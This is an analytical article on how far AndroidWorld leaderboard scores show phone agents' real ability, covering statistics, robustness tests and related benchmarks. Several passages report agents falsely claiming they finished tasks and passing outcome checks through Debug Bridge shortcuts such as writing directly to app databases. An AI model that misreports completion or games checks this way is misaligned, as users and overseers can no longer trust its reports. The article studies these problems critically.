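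MAI-UI-8B, a trained model listed at 70.7% on the leaderboard, completed 60 of the 116 tasks (51.7%) in each of four runs by Lim and colleagues. Luck is a less likely explanation for a gap this wide. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study by other researchers, three screen-based agents scored within about 1.5 points of their listed results.

### One base model and one step budget for every agent

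In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed many of these differences. They ran three open-source agents and their own agent, Coati, on all 116 tasks with the same base model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), task instances, step budgets and official checks.

Coati runs as an app on the phone and controls it through Android's accessibility service. The other agents normally control the phone from a computer through the Android Debug Bridge. Ying and colleagues tested one of them, Google's Artemis, both with the Debug Bridge and with the same screen-only access as Coati.

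| Agent | Trials | Success rate (%) | Solved in all three trials (%) | False claims of completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coati | 3 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 5.4 |
| Artemis, screen only | 3 | 77.6 | 69.8 | – |
| Artemis, with Debug Bridge | 1 | 76.5 | – | – |
| FinalRun | 1 | 59.9 | – | 14.5 |
| Midscene.js | 1 | 59.1 | – | 7.5 |

The last column shows how often the official check rejected an agent's claim that it had finished a task. About one in seven of FinalRun's claims was false. Artemis didn't report its claims in a form that Ying and colleagues could count.

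These agents' developers report much higher scores of 99.1% for Artemis, 97.4% for FinalRun and 93.1% for Midscene.js. Ying and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the step budget. The released versions plan for up to about 120 steps, but the official budget for a simple task is about ten, and most failures under that budget came from running out of steps.

Their other reason is that some of the published successes relied on shortcuts through the Debug Bridge, such as writing directly to an app's database. They gave no credit for these shortcuts, so Artemis's similar scores with and without the Debug Bridge don't show how much the shortcuts can raise a score.

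They don't think the base model is the cause, since one of the leaderboard's near-perfect entries used Gemini 3.7, which they consider no stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lim and colleagues' results, in which FinalRun scored 71.6% with an older Gemini model, also suggest that the base model isn't the cause.

However, Coati is Ying and colleagues' own agent, and they had prepared it for these conditions. After an earlier full run scored 72.4%, they fixed recurring faults, such as stopping while it still had steps left, and then ran the three trials in the table. The other agents ran as released, with settings meant for longer runs, so some of Coati's lead may reflect that preparation.

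Coati checks its own work before it declares a task finished. When Ying and colleagues ran it once without this check, 8.0% of its claims of completion were false, compared with 5.4% with the check. The success rate was no higher with the check, averaging 86.5% compared with 89.7% in the run without it. Minitap's final check had no significant effect on success either.

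## What does a high score show about an agent's ability to use a phone?

### How much of a score is luck

Most leaderboard scores come from a single attempt at each of the 116 tasks, so luck can change a score by several points. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates consistent with an observed score. The Wilson interval suits AndroidWorld because it still works when an agent completes nearly every task, whereas the simplest textbook interval has zero width at a score of 100%.

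```
p = share of tasks completed
n = number of tasks
z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
```

DroidRun completed 106 of the 116 tasks (91.4%), for which the formula gives an interval of about 85% to 95%. Surfer 2, another agent on the leaderboard, completed 101 tasks (87.1%), and its interval runs from about 80% to 92%. The two intervals overlap so much that a lead of five tasks is weak evidence that DroidRun is better. Even a perfect score has an interval of 96.8% to 100%, which overlaps with the interval for AGI-0's 97.4%.

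These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that task results are independent, and tasks in the same app tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that can't use the calendar's date picker, for example, may fail several of the 17 calendar tasks for that one reason. The 116 results therefore contain less information than 116 independent results would.

A standard formula for grouped data multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a group and r is the correlation within it. With AndroidWorld's roughly 5.8 tasks per app, an r of only 0.1 would raise the variance by nearly half and widen the interval by about a fifth, giving DroidRun a range of roughly 84% to 96%. The 0.1 is illustrative, and the real correlation probably differs between agents.

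Repeating the tasks helps, but the repeats aren't independent. The early version of Minitap succeeded in 193 of 232 runs across two seeds, or 83.2%. Treating those runs as independent gives an interval of 77.8% to 87.5%. Favreau and colleagues instead recalculated the score many times from randomly redrawn sets of tasks and runs, which gave a wider interval of 76.7% to 89.2%. For their final system, which averaged 98.0% over three seeds, the same method gave 96.0% to 99.7%.

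Ignoring this structure can make a score look much more certain than it is. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, researchers at Meta simulated results based on data from DigiWorld, their own phone benchmark. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 17% of the time when they accounted only for random variation between repeated runs. The researchers recommend calculating a success rate for each app and averaging those rates. On AndroidWorld, that would give the single drawing task as much weight as all 17 calendar tasks combined.

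### One attempt or the best of three

Some developers report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it has a 93.6% chance (1 − 0.4³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 21.6% chance (0.6³) of succeeding all three times.

An agent's results can differ considerably between attempts at the same task. Minitap's early version solved 90.5% of tasks at least once in two runs, but only 75.9% both times. Cheng and colleagues list Step-GUI-8B, a trained model, at 67.7% with one attempt and 80.2% with three. The three-attempt score is close to the 80% human reference, but the two engineers who set that reference probably had one attempt at each task.

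The Meta researchers argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for phone agents. It comes from code generation, where a program that fails its tests does no harm and can be thrown away. A failed attempt on a phone, however, changes the phone. AndroidWorld undoes the changes before the next attempt, but a user would be left with the wrong calendar entry or a message sent to the wrong person.

### Repeating a recording without looking

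*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also rates ten existing benchmarks for screen-using agents against five requirements. AndroidWorld fully meets three because it checks stored state, uses real apps and runs in isolation from outside services. It partly meets the other two, which concern varied conditions and automatic feasibility checks. Each of the other nine benchmarks fails at least one requirement outright. The comparison isn't neutral, because the researchers wrote the requirements and built DigiWorld to meet all five, but the two weaknesses they found in AndroidWorld are real.

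Researchers built an agent that never looks at the screen to show why variation matters. It stores the taps and typing from one successful attempt by a capable model, then repeats them in the same order. The recording will work again if the task always starts from the same state and the software always responds the same way.

This replay agent's expected score is the original agent's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts produces a usable recording. If the original agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Given enough attempts, replay can therefore solve any task that the original agent has some chance of completing.

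| Benchmark | Original model (%) | Replay agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld | 45.7 | 6.9 |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from a fixed state. DigiWorld varies the values, the app's existing data, the visual theme and the starting screen, and the replay agent managed little beyond simple navigation there.

The researchers didn't run this experiment on AndroidWorld, so this is an inference. Most recordings would fail on a new seed, because a recording that types "lemons" would enter the wrong item when the instruction asks for rye bread. But many developers test on one fixed seed, often 30, which keeps the values and decoys the same from run to run. A recording made on that seed should often work again. For tasks such as switching a setting on or off, replay might work on any seed.

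None of this is evidence that any leaderboard agent replays recordings. A more ordinary risk is that developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes one set of task instances. Favreau and colleagues guarded against this by testing their final system on held-out seeds.

Changing the seed still doesn't change how the phone looks. On DigiWorld, the researchers compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one respect. Claude's success rates differed by an average of 18.6 points when the values in the task changed and 16.1 points when only the visual theme changed. Part of each difference is chance, because even two identical set-ups would rarely give identical results. Still, the theme seems to affect success nearly as much as the values do.

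### What happens when the phone misbehaves

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, tested this on AndroidWorld itself. They kept its 116 tasks and success checks but added 24 kinds of disturbance, in three groups:

- State disturbances change how the screen looks, for example through larger text, dark mode, landscape orientation or a half-loaded page.
- Transition disturbances put an unexpected screen in the agent's way, such as an advertisement, a permission request or a message notification.
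- Action disturbances interfere with what the agent does. A tap may arrive late or not at all, or the app may hang.

Each task had one disturbance, which was the same for every agent. Agents could take 20 times as many steps as a person needed, so they had time to close a pop-up or wait for a page to load. Liu and colleagues ran six versions of GUI-Owl, an open model trained to operate screens, with and without the disturbances:

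| Agent | Undisturbed (%) | Disturbed (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8 | 48.3 | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7 | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1 | 29.7 | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9 | 37.1 | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7 | 43.1 | 24.6 |

With the disturbances on, the agents lost between a quarter and nearly half of their successes. The study also tested two UI-TARS models but took their undisturbed scores from an earlier paper, so the falls for those two are less reliable. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best agent on the undisturbed phone, came second to a much smaller model on the disturbed one. Each task was run only once, so that change of order could be luck, but luck can't easily explain falls of 13 to 25 points across all six models.

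Changes to the screen's appearance lowered agents' performance most consistently. Agents kept tapping where a button would normally have been, sometimes dozens of times. Missed taps did less harm because agents tend to try again when nothing happens. The effects of pop-ups varied widely. In one run, GUI-Owl-32B opened a fake security warning, went into the security settings and never returned to its recording task, which it had completed when no warning appeared. Other agents closed the pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task.

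Message notifications caused the largest fall, from an average of 73.3% to 13.3%, although judging by the percentages, this is probably based on only about five tasks.

Liu and colleagues then had GUI-Owl-7B run an extra check before each action. The model looked for repeated failures, actions without effect, pop-ups and signs that it had left the task, and tried to recover if it found any. This cut the number of failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances, and by nine without them. The disturbances had apparently exposed weaknesses that also made the agent fail tasks when there were no disturbances.

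All of these agents scored below 70% to begin with. Scaffolded agents that score in the high nineties may cope better, since some look for loops and check their own work, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any of them.

### Apps and tasks that AndroidWorld leaves out

AndroidWorld's apps must work offline and without a login, which rules out most popular commercial services. Rawles and colleagues point out that open-source apps may be harder to operate, but using a poorly designed recipe app doesn't test whether an agent can compare products in an online shop or follow a conversation in a work chat.

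In *MobileWorld*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added some of these missing services by running open-source equivalents on their own servers. Mattermost stands in for Slack, Mastodon for X, and a modified shopping app for an online store. Because the researchers control the servers, they can still check the outcome in a database.

MobileWorld's tasks are also longer. An agent using GPT-5 averaged 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. About 62.2% of MobileWorld's tasks involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% of AndroidWorld's. In 45 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, the instruction leaves out something essential, so the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. Another 40 tasks require outside tools.

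Kong and colleagues contrast their best result, 51.7%, with scores above 90% on AndroidWorld, but those scores belong to different agents. Comparing the same agent on both benchmarks is more informative:

| Agent | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3 | 43.2 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 68.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8 | 13.3 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7 | 17.1 |
| Step-GUI-4B | 63.9 | 16.1 |
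| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.3 | 51.3 |

The first three rows come from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, which ran each agent on three seeds. Cheng and colleagues list the scores in the other three rows, which may come from different set-ups. All six rows exclude tasks that need a user's reply or outside tools, so those demands don't explain the drops in score.

AndroidWorld scores are poor predictors of MobileWorld scores in this table. UI-Venus-1.5-8B has the highest AndroidWorld score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points lower on AndroidWorld but three times as high on MobileWorld. One plausible reason is that the small trained models have learned the kinds of short tasks in AndroidWorld, while a large general-purpose model is better at planning long tasks. Differences in set-up could explain some of the 34-point gap on MobileWorld, but probably not all of it.

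An agent's success also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* adds 45 task templates with the same style of check, covering jobs such as changing many items at once, filtering by several conditions or finding out which apps may use the phone's location. The three screen-based agents that had scored 58% to 69% on AndroidWorld completed only 22% to 33% of these. The sample is deliberately unfavourable, because the paper picks jobs that touchscreens handle badly, but people do want such jobs done.

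### Passing a task without using the screen

AndroidWorld checks only the outcome, so an agent with access to the Android Debug Bridge could write "lemons, 4" directly into the shopping-list app's database and score 1 without opening the app.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* measured how many tasks general coding agents could complete with the instruction and a command line, but no screenshots or accessibility tree. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks and 51.9% of MobileWorld's. It scored slightly higher than GUI-Owl-1.5-32B on AndroidWorld and much higher on MobileWorld.

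The researchers also worked out command-line solutions to 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks (88.8%) by hand, with help from a language model. These solutions took an average of 3.7 steps. The other 13 tasks require actions such as reading a photographed receipt, drawing, or recording sound. An agent could therefore, in principle, score well above the human reference without visual input.

Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. Someone who wants a file deleted may not care whether the agent tapped through menus or issued a command, and the command is quicker. But the result doesn't show whether the agent could operate an app that offers no such access, and an ordinary phone doesn't let outside commands edit an app's private database. Shortcuts can also skip work that the app would have done. For example, a calendar entry written directly into the database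 may never trigger its reminder.

The leaderboard lists whether an agent receives screenshots or the accessibility tree, but it has no column for direct commands, so readers can't tell from it which agents used them. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* discloses its use of direct commands, but Ying and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind among the published successes of agents that normally work through the screen.

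### Training on the test, and errors in the results

An agent can also score well because it has trained on similar tasks. V-Droid, which scored 59.5% in 2025, was trained on AndroidWorld's own apps and tasks. MobileRL's training tasks also came from the benchmark's templates, filled in with different values. New values stop a model from memorising answers, but it still trains on the same kinds of task in the same apps.

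Cheng and colleagues kept the benchmark's instructions out of their training data and checked whether the data still resembled the test. Only 3.5% of their training instructions closely resembled a test instruction, by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Removing the most similar 10% barely lowered the score. Removing the most similar 40% lowered it clearly more than removing the same number at random, which they attribute to the loss of basic app functions from the training data.

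Training raised one model's AndroidWorld score by 17.1 points, from 47.6% to 64.7%, and its MobileWorld score by 8.3 points, from 9.4% to 17.7%. Some of the skill therefore carried over to apps it hadn't practised on, but the model still depended on knowing the apps.

Developers can fit a scaffold to the benchmark in much the same way. Minitap's 27 rounds of improvement added about 15 points on AndroidWorld, but 7.1 points (interval −0.5 to 14.7) on the simple web tasks of MobileMiniWoB++, which Favreau and colleagues didn't use during development.

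Some published results have contained mistakes. According to an August 2025 note on the leaderboard, Minitap's developers had labelled some runs as successful although the agent had taken wrong actions, including runs on a note-taking task and a browser puzzle. A day later, the developers had corrected the note-taking error. Readers could find the problem because Minitap had published its runs, but several other entries have no runs to inspect.

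The official checks are also sometimes wrong. Zhang found five faulty templates, and Favreau and colleagues blamed the environment or the check for six of the 105 runs that Minitap's single-agent version failed.

The step budget affects scores far more than the corrections to the checks do. Zhang's own agent scored 96.3% with corrected checks and up to 100 actions per task, but 81.0% with the official checks and budget. Since the corrections changed at most 3.4% of any agent's results, most of that 15-point gap comes from tasks that the agent completed in more actions than the official budget allows.
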